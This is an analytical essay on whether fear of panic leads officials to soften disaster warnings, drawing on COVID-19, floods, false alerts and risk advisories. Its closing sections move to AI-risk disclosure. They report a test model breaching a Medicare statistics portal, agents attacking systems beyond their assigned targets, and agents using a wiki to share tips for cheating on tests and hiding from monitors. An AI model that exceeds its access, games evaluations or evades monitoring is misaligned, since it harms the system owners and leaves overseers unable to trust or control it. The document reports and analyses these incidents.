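### COVID-19: New York and Wuhan

New York City confirmed its first case of COVID-19 on 1 March 2020. The next day Mayor Bill de Blasio used Twitter to encourage New Yorkers to go on with their lives and get out on the town, and he recommended a film. Three days later he rode the subway to show there was nothing to fear. He announced the closing of the schools on 15 March. By the end of June more than 20,000 people in the city had died of the disease.

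It isn't clear that de Blasio thought the danger was greater than he made it sound. The city had very few tests at first, and genetic studies later showed that the virus had been spreading undetected for weeks. City officials were saying that casual contact carried little risk. Some of his health staff were more worried and pressed him to close things sooner, so by the second week of March he had at least heard a grimmer view. But he argued that closing schools would deprive poor children of meals and hospital workers of childcare. Officials also wanted to protect Chinatown, where customers had stayed away since January. These reasons, and the fact that officials underestimated the virus, explain his advice well enough without any fear of panic.

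Officials in Wuhan, where the first known outbreak of COVID-19 occurred, knew more than they said. On 30 December 2019 the doctor Li Wenliang warned former classmates in a private chat about a cluster of patients with a SARS-like illness. On 3 January police made him sign a statement that his messages were untrue and had disturbed social order. For the next two weeks the authorities told the public that there was no clear evidence of the virus spreading between people. The Associated Press later obtained documents from a confidential teleconference on 14 January, at which the head of China's National Health Commission called the outbreak the most severe challenge since SARS in 2003. On 18 January one Wuhan neighbourhood held a banquet for tens of thousands of families. The government did not announce that the virus was spreading between people until 20 January.

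More than 3,000 people fell ill in those six days, according to the same Associated Press investigation. Wuhan's mayor said on state television on 27 January that a local government could release such information only once higher authorities had authorised it.

The police reprimand for disturbing social order is weak evidence that officials feared panic, because Chinese authorities use this charge against many kinds of unwelcome speech, including complaints that could hardly frighten anybody. Wuhan and its province were also holding their annual political meetings that January, which gave local leaders particular reasons to avoid bad news. The rules on authorisation and a political system that punishes embarrassing disclosures would have been enough to silence them. Some officials may sincerely have expected a frightened public to behave badly, but we can't tell how many from their insistence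 on social order.

### Valencia: the alert at 8:11 pm

Floods in the Spanish province of Valencia killed about 230 people on 29 October 2024. The national weather agency had issued its highest warning for rain at about 7:30 that morning. Around midday Carlos Mazón, the regional president, said the storm would weaken by 6 pm. His emergency committee met at 5 pm, and the regional government sent an alert to mobile phones at 8:11 pm. By then many victims were already dead or trapped, often in garages or on ground floors. The alert told people to avoid travelling but did not advise them to go upstairs.

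An investigating judge in Catarroja has since questioned many of those involved and treated the alert as late and wrong in its content. The main suspect is Salomé Pradas, the regional minister responsible for emergencies. Soon after the flood, she said in a television interview that a technician had told her about the phone-alert system at about 8 pm. In court in April 2025, she argued that the alert was the technical staff's responsibility.

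She also blamed a lack of information. Flooding from the Poyo ravine caused many of the deaths, but the river authority sent no message about the ravine between 4:13 and 6:43 pm, while the water rose enormously. The judge has given this defence little weight because emergency calls and television pictures had shown how bad things were.

Spanish newspapers' accounts of the testimony describe long discussions in the committee about the wording of the alert and whether the region could legally order people to stay indoors. They have also reported phone messages that Pradas gave to the court, in which Mazón's chief of staff urged her to stay calm and drop the idea of confining people. This is the closest the widely reported evidence comes to showing a fear of alarming the public. But the call for calm was directed at Pradas herself, and the chief of staff could have objected to confining a whole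 province because he thought it illegal or politically disastrous, or because he had not grasped how serious the flood was.

So far, confusion about the danger, the law and who was in charge explains the delay better than any belief about how people would react. Mazón resigned in November 2025 after a year of questions about his long lunch on the afternoon of the flood, which is another reason not to treat the case as an example of the panic myth.

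### Which cases are strongest

The table ranks the cases by how well the evidence supports the claim that fear of panic changed what the public heard.

| Case | Did anyone responsible name panic or alarm as a reason? | Would other motives have been enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Fukushima worst-case scenario | Yes, after the leak | Perhaps, but not clearly |
| Thai tsunami warning | Yes, a named seismologist within three days | Probably: tourism, blame and uncertainty |
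| Trump and COVID-19 | Yes, on tape at the time | Probably: markets and re-election |
| L'Aquila | A wish to calm people, on tape beforehand | For speaking publicly, but not for saying there was no danger |
| Fukushima radiation forecasts | Yes, weeks later | Yes |
| Wuhan | Only "social order" | Yes |
| "Meltdown" at Fukushima | No | Yes |
| New York City | No | Yes |
| Valencia | Not clearly | Yes |

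The order of the top three is debatable. Trump's statement is the most direct and would rank first if only a stated motive mattered. The worst-case scenario ranks above it because fewer other motives would explain why officials denied that the document existed. None of the nine cases clearly satisfies all three questions.

In the first four cases, people who shaped the message wanted to avoid frightening the public, and their words reflected it. This makes it hard to argue that the panic myth never affects a warning. But most of them also had other reasons to withhold or soften the warning. When avoiding alarm also serves officials' careers, their own accounts are poor evidence of which motive drove them.

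These cases don't show how often officials withhold warnings for fear of panic. Alkalai Tavori and colleagues note that much of what researchers know about disaster myths and decisions comes from past events and official investigations, and investigators mostly look into failures. Suppose officials play down 100 dangers and only five turn into disasters. The public may hear about those five, while the other 95 leave no inquiry, wiretap or leaked memo. If Kondo's scenario had stayed secret, only a small group would know that the Japanese government had considered evacuating Tokyo.

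The cases missing from the record could make the problem look worse or better. Fear of panic may silence officials far more often than the record suggests. Or many of the silences may have been sensible decisions about unlikely dangers, in which case the famous failures make withholding warnings look deadlier than it is. The record also omits officials who expected panic but warned people anyway, because when a warning works, nobody has a reason to ask what the official feared.

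## What frightening warnings do to the people who receive them

An official who warns people frankly can't be sure how they will respond. They might panic, freeze, refuse to believe her or do something useful. Evidence comes from drills and experiments that compared different messages, and from January 2018, when the state of Hawaii accidentally told more than a million people that a missile was about to hit them.

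### Five evacuations of one station

Train operators have often worried that passengers underground will stampede if a loudspeaker mentions an emergency. Proulx and Sime (1991), in *To Prevent 'Panic' In An Underground Emergency*, tested this worry by evacuating Monument station in Newcastle, England, five times and varying what passengers heard.

| What passengers got | First movement | Station clear |
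|---|---|---|
| Alarm bell only | 8 to 9 min | 14 min 47 s |
| Bell and two staff members | 2 to 3 min | 8 min |
| Bell and brief announcements that gave no directions | about 1 min in the concourse, nearly 8 min at the foot of the escalators | 10 min 30 s |
| Bell, two staff members and announcements telling people what to do | under 2 min | 6 min 45 s |
| Bell and improved announcements telling people what to do | under 2 min | 5 min 45 s |

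In Proulx and Sime's study, passengers who heard only a bell took more than eight minutes to start moving, longer than the whole evacuation took with the best announcements. Announcements had to include directions, because those without them left people standing at the foot of the escalators. The fastest evacuation needed no extra staff. Proulx and Sime report that both evacuations with clear directions were rapid and safe, and they conclude that announcements should promptly explain what is happening, what to do and why.

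The researchers ran each version only once, so some of the differences could come from who happened to be in the station. Regular passengers may also have learned from the earlier drills, which would make the later messages look more effective than they were. But practice can't easily explain why the third evacuation took longer than the second, and the nine-minute gap between the first and the last is too large to be explained by a few slow walkers. A bigger limitation is the absence of smoke. The drills show that frank instructions get people moving, but they are weaker evidence of how passengers respond when they can already see a fire.

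### People told why they need a shower

After a chemical release, firefighters may ask a crowd of strangers to undress and wash in a tent. People who refuse could carry the chemical home. Carter, Amlôt and colleagues (2016) write in *Mass Casualty Decontamination in a Chemical or Radiological/Nuclear Incident* that planners who expected panic saw little point in working out how to communicate with the public. In small real incidents, some people refused to cooperate when nobody explained why they needed to wash.

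In *Effective Responder Communication Improves Efficiency and Psychological Outcomes* (2014), Carter, Drury and colleagues tested whether explanations help by sending 111 students in swimwear through a real decontamination unit run by firefighters in protective suits. One group heard why the shower mattered for their health, what the firefighters were doing and how to wash. A second group got only the practical instructions, and a third got very few of those.

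The recommended time in the unit was 9 minutes 30 seconds. Groups who heard the explanations took 10 minutes 48 seconds on average, those given standard instructions took 14 minutes 50 seconds, and those given brief instructions took 11 minutes 50 seconds. The average for brief instructions was shorter than for standard ones partly because one group rushed through in 8 minutes 30 seconds and may not have washed properly. Observers who watched the videos saw the most disobedience and confusion among students given brief instructions.

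The explanations also seem to have made the idea of a real incident less frightening. Among students who heard them, the anxiety they expected to feel in a real incident fell from 5.9 before the shower to 5.1 after it, on a seven-point scale. The other two groups showed no significant change.

The explanations probably achieved less than the experiment suggests. The firefighters were told to be as helpful as possible to the students who heard the explanations and to offer nothing extra to the others, so kindness may account for part of the effect. The brief version also always came first, which gave the firefighters practice before the full version. And the three groups did not differ significantly in how willing they said they would be to shower in a real emergency. Still, these results don't support officials who withhold explanations to keep people calm.

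### Thirty-eight minutes in Hawaii

On 13 January 2018, many people in Hawaii thought they were about to die, unlike anyone in Newcastle or the decontamination tent. At 8:07 am, during a routine test, a state employee sent a real alert to phones across the islands. It said that a ballistic missile was on its way, that people should seek immediate shelter, and that this was not a drill. Officials corrected the mistake on social media after 13 minutes, but phones did not get a correction for 38 minutes.

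MPR News' *Missile alert mistake feeds doubts about real emergency* (2018) described a "doomsday panic" in which parents clutched their children in bathtubs, students ran across a university campus to reach buildings, and drivers left their cars on a highway to shelter in a tunnel. These people were surely terrified, but they followed the alert's instructions. The parents stayed with their children, and the drivers moved to a place that would protect them much better than their cars in a nuclear explosion.

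Jennifer Trivedi of the Disaster Research Center flew to Hawaii and began interviewing people two days later. She said in the University of Delaware's *False-alarm lessons* that almost nobody used the word "panic" and that the most common reaction was confusion, as people did not know where to shelter or whether to fetch their children from school.

Gissing and Avci (2018), in *The Hawaii nuclear alert*, analysed interviews that 207 people had given to news organisations. Their counts include:

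- 136 who took what the researchers classed as protective action, such as sheltering, packing supplies, gathering family or warning others
- 43 who tried to shelter in the building where they were
- 51 who described feeling fearful, 21 who said they felt panicked and 13 who felt calm
- 18 who did not know what to do
- 16 who did nothing, seven of them because they thought nothing could be done

These figures are rough at best, because reporters choose whom to interview and rarely ask everyone the same questions. The researchers also defined protective action broadly, counting 22 people who called or texted others to express their emotions, even though this could not protect anyone from a missile.

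*Death was not in the agenda for the day* (DeYoung, Sutton and colleagues, 2019) instead surveyed volunteers recruited online. Most did not immediately take shelter, according to the University of Georgia's *Don't panic*. They looked for news, checked social media and watched what others were doing, which disaster researchers call "milling". The volunteers may have differed from the people reporters found, but the two studies conflict less than they seem to, since someone could check the news and then shelter in a bathtub.

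Milling, or looking for confirmation before acting, helped during the false alarm because people who checked the news found out sooner that there was no missile. In a real attack it could have been fatal, because people would have had less than 12 to 15 minutes to take shelter, according to the Hawaii Department of Defense's *FAQs related to the ballistic missile false alert*. Someone who spent eight minutes looking for confirmation might not have reached a concrete building.

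The alert was frightening enough. Its main fault, apart from being false, was that it told people to find shelter without saying what counted as shelter. In the experiments in *Milling and public warnings*, longer phone messages made people less inclined to search for confirmation before acting. The 90-character limit on American phone alerts has since risen to 360 on newer phones. In a real attack, adding a few words such as "go to the middle of a concrete building, away from windows" might have saved more time than describing the missile in more frightening terms.

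Hawaii's false missile alert did harm, even if few people panicked. Nickolas Jones and Roxane Cohen Silver analysed 1.2 million tweets from 14,830 people who were probably residents of Hawaii. The University of California, Irvine's *Tweets show lingering fear after Hawaii's false missile alert* reports that anxiety in the tweets rose by 3.4 percent every 15 minutes until the all-clear, or by about 9 percent over the 38 minutes if the increases compounded. Some people remained unusually anxious for at least two days. According to The Psychologist, the effect lasted longest among people who had seemed least anxious before. Counts of anxious words don't show how many people were badly affected, but DeYoung and colleagues also found lingering symptoms associated with traumatic stress.

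Fear may have had some useful effects too. For *Level of Emergency Preparedness Before and After a False Missile Alert* (2019), Qureshi, Glauberman and colleagues surveyed 209 residents of Oahu, Hawaii. Those who had been more anxious during the alert were more likely to make and practise an emergency plan afterwards. The fright may have caused them to prepare, but people who worry easily may also be more likely to make plans anyway.

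### Stronger words about storms

In 2012 the US National Weather Service began adding likely consequences to some tornado warnings. An ordinary warning includes the tornado's location and instructions to take cover. The new ones might also warn that the tornado will destroy mobile homes or could kill people caught outside.

In three experiments reported in *Communicating Increased Risk* (2016), Mark Casteel asked participants to read a warning and decide whether to take shelter. More of them chose to shelter when the warning described the consequences.

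Warnings can also be worded too strongly. In *The Influence of Consequence-Based Messages on Public Responses to Tornado Warnings*, Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015) randomly assigned people in tornado-prone parts of the United States to read warnings that described milder or more severe consequences. More severe consequences made people more likely to say they would protect themselves, but only up to a point. The most severe wording mainly changed how people said they would protect themselves, with more saying they would leave home for somewhere safer and fewer saying they would shelter where they were.

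Leaving home as a tornado approaches is dangerous for most people in a solid house, because a tornado can easily throw a car, but it is sensible for someone in a mobile home with a strong building nearby and plenty of time. In an invented example, a tornado hits a neighbourhood of 1,000 people and kills 1 percent of those who shelter at home, 5 percent of those in cars and 4 percent of those who ignore the warning. A moderate warning leads 600 people to shelter, 100 to drive away and 300 to do nothing, so 23 die. A terrifying warning leads 650 to shelter, 250 to drive away and 100 to do nothing, and 23 still die. The second warning would look much more successful in a survey that counted only whether people "took action", because 200 more people did.

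On 31 May 2013, a huge tornado approached Oklahoma City, 11 days after another had killed 24 people in a nearby suburb. A television forecaster advised viewers who couldn't get underground to drive south. Many people took to the roads and got stuck in traffic. The tornado weakened before it reached the worst jams, but it killed eight people farther west, all of them in vehicles. The recent disaster had given people good reason to be afraid, so the broadcast was probably not the only reason they drove, but the episode shows why a frightening warning needs to tell people the right action to take.

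Frightening language can also make the source of a warning somewhat less credible. In *Understanding Public Hurricane Evacuation Decisions and Responses to Forecast and Warning Messages*, Morss, Demuth, Lazo and colleagues (2016) showed Miami residents different messages about the same imaginary hurricane. Those who read about extreme impacts from the storm surge were more willing to evacuate, but they also rated the information as more overblown and its source as less reliable. A message that gave the height of the surge also made people more willing to leave, so a specific fact may achieve much of what dramatic language does.

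All of these experiments asked people about hypothetical storms. *Responses to severe weather warnings and affective decision-making* reports a field experiment with real forecasts, in which warnings that described impacts changed behaviour no more than standard ones. People responded more when the bad weather was closer. Perhaps imminent danger frightens people enough that describing the damage adds little. The weather may also have been too mild for the wording to matter. On present evidence, describing consequences helps somewhat, but officials shouldn't expect real warnings to have as large an effect as those in the hypothetical experiments.

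### How well fear persuades

Psychologists have for decades studied a related kind of message, the "fear appeal", which tries to persuade people by frightening them, such as a photograph of a diseased lung on a cigarette packet. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum et al., 2015) is a meta-analysis of 248 samples with 27,372 people in total.

On average, fear appeals moved people's attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations, a modest effect. A randomly chosen person who had seen a frightening message would score higher than one who hadn't about 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the message had no effect. The effect was about 0.43 when the message also told people that they could protect themselves and that doing so would work, and about 0.21 when it did not.

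In a meta-analysis, Tannenbaum and colleagues looked for circumstances in which fear appeals backfire and found none. This is evidence against the idea that frightening people commonly paralyses them or drives them into denial. Sandman and Lanard had argued in 2003 that moderate fear motivates people who aren't worried enough, but that frightening people who are already very afraid can make things worse. The meta-analysis supports the first claim better than the second. It can't rule out that extreme terror is counterproductive, because experimenters are not allowed to terrify people as much as a missile alert does.

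Most of the studies were also about health. A smoker who reads a leaflet has months to decide what to do, far longer than the minutes people have after a tornado siren. Many of the studies measured people's intentions, which are easier to change than their behavior.

Later work makes the case for fear look somewhat weaker. Kok, Peters, Kessels et al. (2018), in *Ignoring Theory and Misinterpreting Evidence*, object that many experiments do not properly separate the effect of the threat from that of telling people how to avoid it. They think threatening messages work only on people who believe they can do something about the danger, and that campaigners should focus on building that belief. Dorison, Lerner, Heller et al. (2022) then tested messages about COVID-19 on nearly 16,000 people in 84 countries. Messages about potential losses made people more anxious than messages about potential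 gains, but had little or no effect on what they intended to do. The messages were fairly gentle, and people already knew about the virus by the time of the study. The result fits Sandman and Lanard's view that fear is most useful when people are not yet worried.

The two researchers give an example from North Carolina in 2003, when the state's epidemiologist, Jeff Engel, told reporters that fear was appropriate because a mosquito could kill people by giving them a rare form of encephalitis. The local Wal-Mart sold out of insect repellent. Only 12 or 13 people in the state had caught the disease in nearly 40 years, so some customers probably did more than the danger called for. But repellent is cheap, and nobody reported customers fighting over it.

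### Announcing a disaster that will probably not happen

Frightening people is harder to justify when the danger is real but unlikely. On 8 August 2024, a magnitude 7.1 earthquake struck near the Nankai Trough, an undersea fault along Japan's Pacific coast. That evening the Japan Meteorological Agency announced that the chance of a much larger earthquake there was higher than usual. Officials think such an earthquake and its tsunami could kill around 300,000 people in the worst case. The advisory lasted a week and was the first of its kind since the system began in 2019.

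The agency based its estimate on 1,437 past earthquakes around the world with a magnitude of at least 7. Six were followed within a week by a nearby earthquake of magnitude 8 or more. That is about one in 240, compared with roughly one in 1,000 for the Nankai Trough in an ordinary week. The government asked people to check their supplies and evacuation routes but otherwise to go on with their lives.

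Many people bought water and rice, and some travellers cancelled summer holiday trips, but people did not flee the coast. Trains ran more slowly on part of the main line between Tokyo and Osaka, and the prime minister cancelled a visit to Central Asia. Shirahama, a resort that closed its beaches for the week, estimated its losses at about ¥500 million. Rice ran short in many supermarkets that month, though stocks were already low after a poor harvest.

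Takahide Kiuchi, an economist at Nomura Research Institute, estimated that the advisory would reduce travel spending by ¥196.4 billion, or about $1.3 billion. His estimate was based on assumed cancellations, and it overstates the cost to the country because people who cancel a beach holiday can spend the money on something else or go later.

Whether the advisory was worth its cost depends mostly on whether people did something useful, such as moving a bed away from a bookcase or learning which hill to climb. If the extra preparation would have saved 10 percent of 300,000 people had the big earthquake come that week, the advisory saved 125 lives on average (30,000 divided by 240). If Kiuchi's figure is right, each cost about $11 million, slightly less than the US Department of Transportation considers it worth spending to prevent a death. If preparation would have saved only 1 percent, each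 life cost over $100 million. Closing a beach is much more expensive, though it also protects people in one of the worst places to be when a tsunami arrives.

Another strong earthquake hit the same area in January 2025, but the agency assessed it within hours and issued no advisory. In December 2025, a magnitude 7.5 earthquake in the north led to the first advisory under a similar system for Hokkaido and the Sanriku coast. Officials put the chance of a magnitude 8 earthquake in the following week at about one in 100. They asked people to be ready to evacuate, but did not ask them to leave. The larger earthquake did not come that week either.

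Japan's hotels might have lost guests even if officials had said nothing. In 2025 a rumour spread in Hong Kong that disaster would strike Japan on 5 July. It came from a comic book whose author claimed to have prophetic dreams. The Meteorological Agency said that nobody can predict earthquakes to the day, but visits from Hong Kong still fell by about a third in June from a year earlier.

In early 2025, astronomers warned that 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres across, had a small chance of hitting Earth on 22 December 2032. An impact could have destroyed a city. NASA and the European Space Agency published the odds and updated them as observations came in. NASA's estimate passed 1 percent in late January and peaked at 3.1 percent on 18 February, the highest on record for an object of that size. Within a week it had fallen almost to zero.

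We should expect the odds of impact to rise at first for many asteroids that will miss, even though the rise looks alarming. Suppose astronomers can only narrow the asteroid's path to a strip 410,000 kilometres wide, and it is equally likely to pass anywhere in it. Earth is about 12,700 kilometres across, so the chance of impact is 3.1 percent. If new observations halve the strip's width and Earth is still inside, the chance doubles. Usually a later observation leaves Earth outside the strip, and the chance drops to zero. Astronomers said repeatedly that this was the likely outcome, so it didn't look like an embarrassing reversal when the odds fell.

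The asteroid made headlines and inspired many jokes, but there were no reports that people fled or emptied the shops. The warning mostly took up telescope time. This is only weak evidence that the public can handle bad news, because the danger was nearly eight years away and officials asked nobody to do anything. Good surveys of how people felt would be more informative. But the case is still a useful reply to an official who thinks that a 3 percent chance of losing a city is too frightening to publish.

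### False alarms and trust

None of these unlikely dangers materialised, and most unlikely dangers don't. If people treat each warning as a mistake, the next one may not work.

After the false missile alert, one Hawaii resident told MPR News that they would "have to think twice before acting on any future advisory". Some of the people DeYoung and colleagues surveyed did not trust local government to handle future emergencies. However, they said they would be more likely to trust a future tsunami warning than a future missile warning, so the loss of trust may have been partly limited to missile alerts. DeYoung told the University of Georgia that disaster research more broadly shows that false alarms generally don't lead people to disregard later warnings.

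Tornado records suggest that false alarms erode trust in warnings. About three in four US tornado warnings are false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared parts of the country with different false alarm rates. Where the rate was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed between 12 and 29 percent more people than their strength, timing and location would otherwise predict. The places may also have differed in ways the study could not measure, such as the quality of their houses. But deaths are a better test of trust than questionnaire answers, and even a 12 percent increase would be serious.

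Both findings may be right, since a single false alarm can do little damage even if people learn to wait after years of them. Either way, the concern is that people will react too little, so it can't justify staying silent to prevent panic. It is a reason for officials to warn a smaller area, state the odds, and explain promptly why nothing happened. Hawaii's officials took 38 minutes to send a correction to people's phones, partly because they thought they needed federal permission, as Gissing and Avci report. The state now requires two people to send an alert and can cancel one much more quickly.

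Frightening warnings are hardest to justify when people can't act on them. Hawaii had no designated public fallout shelters, and some people who received the missile alert just waited to die. If there had been a missile and no way to survive it, the warning would have frightened people without saving anyone. But officials are rarely certain that nothing will help, and most people some distance from a nuclear explosion can improve their chances by getting indoors. Even a warning that can't save someone may give her time to call her mother, and she might well prefer that to 12 minutes of calm.

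## Whether fear of panic shapes what is said about catastrophic AI risk

No minister, official or AI developer seems to have said publicly that they held back information about catastrophic AI risk because people would panic. After Fukushima, the 2004 tsunami and the first months of COVID-19, someone involved did say something like this. People working on AI may still have had that motive without admitting it. The Japanese officials who hid the worst-case scenario explained themselves only after a leak, and AI companies came under heavy pressure about their disclosures only in the summer of 2026. But the attribution test requires a record or witness statement that explicitly gives fear of panic as a reason, and there is none for AI so far.

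The closest public statements are requests for a calmer tone. On 21 September 2026, AFP asked members of a United Nations scientific panel on AI about Jacob Coxon, who had left the AI company Anthropic and said that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". According to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*, Joelle Barral, a panel member who works for Google DeepMind, replied that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, said that if one side shouts, the other can too.

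Barral's employer sells AI, so she may have commercial reasons to prefer less frightening language. But neither she nor Bengio proposed hiding a danger from the public, and Bengio asked for a worldwide discussion of how severe the risks are. Someone can object to alarming rhetoric because it goes beyond the evidence, without expecting it to cause panic.

The Korea Times' *AI's risks are no reason for panic* (2026) argues that recent incidents call for "prudence more than panic". Here "panic" seems to mean excessive worry. The editorial says experts don't agree that extinction is likely, so there is no reason to think its writer was hiding a graver view.

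### What governments have told the public

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, came closest to saying that he worried about causing alarm. In a speech in London on 26 October 2023, he said that in the most extreme and unlikely cases humanity could lose control of AI. He then told people not to lose sleep over it yet and added, "I don't want to be alarmist." On the same day his government published its analysis of the risks, which included an assessment by the intelligence agencies. According to one paper in the analysis, there was not enough evidence to rule out an existential threat from future AI, though many experts thought it very unlikely.

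Someone who heard only the line about sleep would have been less worried than someone who read the papers. But anyone could read them, and the reassurance roughly matched the expert views they reported. Residents of L'Aquila, by contrast, had no way to learn that the scientists were less certain than the official who reassured them. Sunak had another reason to sound relaxed. He wanted AI companies to invest in Britain, and he said in the same speech that he would not rush to regulate them.

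Donald Trump was much more dismissive in September 2026. The Business Times reported in *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* that he rejected warnings that AI poses an existential threat. According to Axios, he thought the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". The Associated Press reported that he promised at the end of the month never to "stifle" the technology. During those same days, AI executives met at the White House and agreed to voluntary controls and outside audits.

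Trump's words about AI would count as a softened warning only if he privately thought the danger was greater than he said. Bob Woodward's recordings showed that this was true of COVID-19, but nothing comparable about AI has come out. Trump may think that the people who warn about extinction are wrong. If he is privately worried, competition with China would be enough to explain why he doesn't say so.

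In 2023, US senators received a classified briefing on AI and later met technology executives in private. Closed meetings could hide alarming views from voters, but they also protect military secrets and let people ask naive questions off camera. We can infer almost nothing about fear of panic from these meetings unless someone who attended explains why they were closed.

The British government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, often publishes unwelcome results. In May 2024 it reported that users could easily get around the safeguards of all five models it tested, though it did not name them. In September 2026 it published results for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship model. The Next Web reported that an early version with some safeguards switched off had attacked systems outside its assigned targets in 29.2 percent of simulated runs, compared with 6.3 percent for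 an earlier OpenAI model.

What an organization leaves out can help us work out its motive. An official who feared panic would hide the finding that a model attacks things nobody asked it to attack, but would care less about hiding the technical details, which few people would understand. An official worried about criminals would publish the finding and leave out whatever could help someone repeat the attack. The institute reports dangerous results, which seems to fit a worry about criminals much better than a fear of panic.

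### Who may read the incident reports

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful AI models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident puts lives in imminent danger, the developer must tell an authority within 24 hours. The same office reviewed Sonoma County's wildfire alerts. The public cannot get the AI reports through California's public records law, but from 2027 the office will publish a yearly summary that combines the incidents and leaves out the companies' names.

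Lawmakers cited trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security as reasons to protect information, though a suspicious reader might think they made the reports confidential to keep people calm. An official could stretch "public safety" to cover fear of panic, but the other three reasons would usually be enough to keep a report private. Confidentiality may also make companies more candid, since an engineer will probably describe a failure in more detail if the report won't be made public.

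The narrow definition of an incident does more to limit what the public learns. It mostly covers events that injure or kill people, and cases where a model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Tyler Johnston, who runs a watchdog group called the Midas Project, says the American transparency laws passed so far would not have covered two of OpenAI's most prominent incidents of 2026. AI agents (models that can carry out tasks on their own) broke into the AI company Hugging Face in one incident and took over a little-used German wiki in the other.

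Johnston was speaking to Nolan (2026) for *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*. Nolan writes that the European Union's AI Act requires developers of models that pose systemic risk to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office within 15 days, or within two days for the worst. The European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had reported the wiki incident but would not say when. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* explains that the EU's code of practice sets deadlines for security breaches and serious harm, and that the wiki incident fits neither category well.

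### Developers who warn loudly

Leaders of AI companies have talked openly about human extinction for years, which we would not expect if the companies were afraid of frightening the public. In May 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis were among more than 350 people who signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war (Goudarzi, 2023).

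The warnings became more urgent in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies and for coordination to slow development, first within the industry and then between countries. Altman wrote that AI could go "very badly", according to The Pulse of NH's *What are the top threats posed by AI*. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra at the highest cybersecurity risk level in its safety rules, which none of its earlier models had reached. The company's new head of alignment research, Kai Chen, said the industry had not solved alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed.

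Staff were at least as blunt. One person quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) put the danger above 10 percent within the next decade and said, "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". According to The Korea Times, Anthropic also wrote in a regulatory filing that its products may pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

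These companies have been much slower to discuss specific incidents. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI all described incidents months after they happened. OpenAI's record is the best documented, mainly because one of its models got into a government website and that country's parliament then demanded an explanation.

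### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI was testing an unreleased model by giving it research questions. The model lacked the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products. While working on a question about government spending on medicines in Australia, it gained access to non-public parts of a statistics website for Medicare, the national health insurance system. OpenAI has found no evidence that the model accessed anyone's medical records.

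Most of the dates below come from emails and text messages tabled in Australia's parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* arranges these messages into a timeline.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The model gets into the Medicare statistics portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | 54 |
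| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tip-offs | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, which runs Medicare, see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public a few days later and said that OpenAI had taken "way too long". OpenAI said it had spent the time between discovery and notice "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Questioned at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before it spoke to those affected. He said it had since learned that it is better to inform people "even with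 partial information", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

Fear of public panic is a poor explanation for the delay because OpenAI could have warned Services Australia privately. The agency took five days to act on the email, so if OpenAI had sent it on 12 August, the portal would probably have gone offline around 17 August. Instead, it stayed up for another 29 days with a weakness that OpenAI knew about but hadn't revealed to the portal's owner.

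Kwon's explanation is plausible, since the company was searching through billions of test and training runs and hadn't faced this kind of problem before. But the wait doesn't seem to have settled the facts. OpenAI's email of 10 September said there was no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. Its public apology 18 days later, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). Either the email left something out, or after four weeks of investigation OpenAI was still learning what had happened.

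OpenAI had other reasons to move slowly. It was courting Australia as a site for huge data centres, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*. It may have broken Australian law. It also had to win over a wary public. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) cites an August survey in which 44 percent of Australians saw AI as a risk and only 17 percent as an opportunity. Still, OpenAI did report the breach, and Kwon agreed that Australia might never have discovered it otherwise, which suggests the company was not determined to bury the incident.

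The Australian officials also seemed worried about publicity in their messages. On 18 September a member of the minister's staff asked whether OpenAI would report the breach publicly. Garrett McDonald, the head of information security at Services Australia, said he would try to get OpenAI to agree to publish nothing "without mutual agreement". The next day someone suggested in another message that they bring in the country's AI Safety Institute, "as we will get asked when they were advised".

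None of the messages in Information Age's timeline up to that date mentions panic. The one about the institute concerns blame. McDonald had a sound security reason to control the timing, because his team was still checking what else the model had done. Officials kept the breach from the public for about two weeks after the email arrived, but for several of those days they did not know whether it was real.

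### The wiki and the unanswered letter

The wiki incident is more suspicious because OpenAI confirmed it only after Reuters reported it. Nolan writes that for about two months, OpenAI's agents used the site as a private message board to share tips for cheating on tests and hiding from human monitors. Independent researchers counted more than 15,000 edits. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressed anyone, which does not rule out pressure from somebody else.

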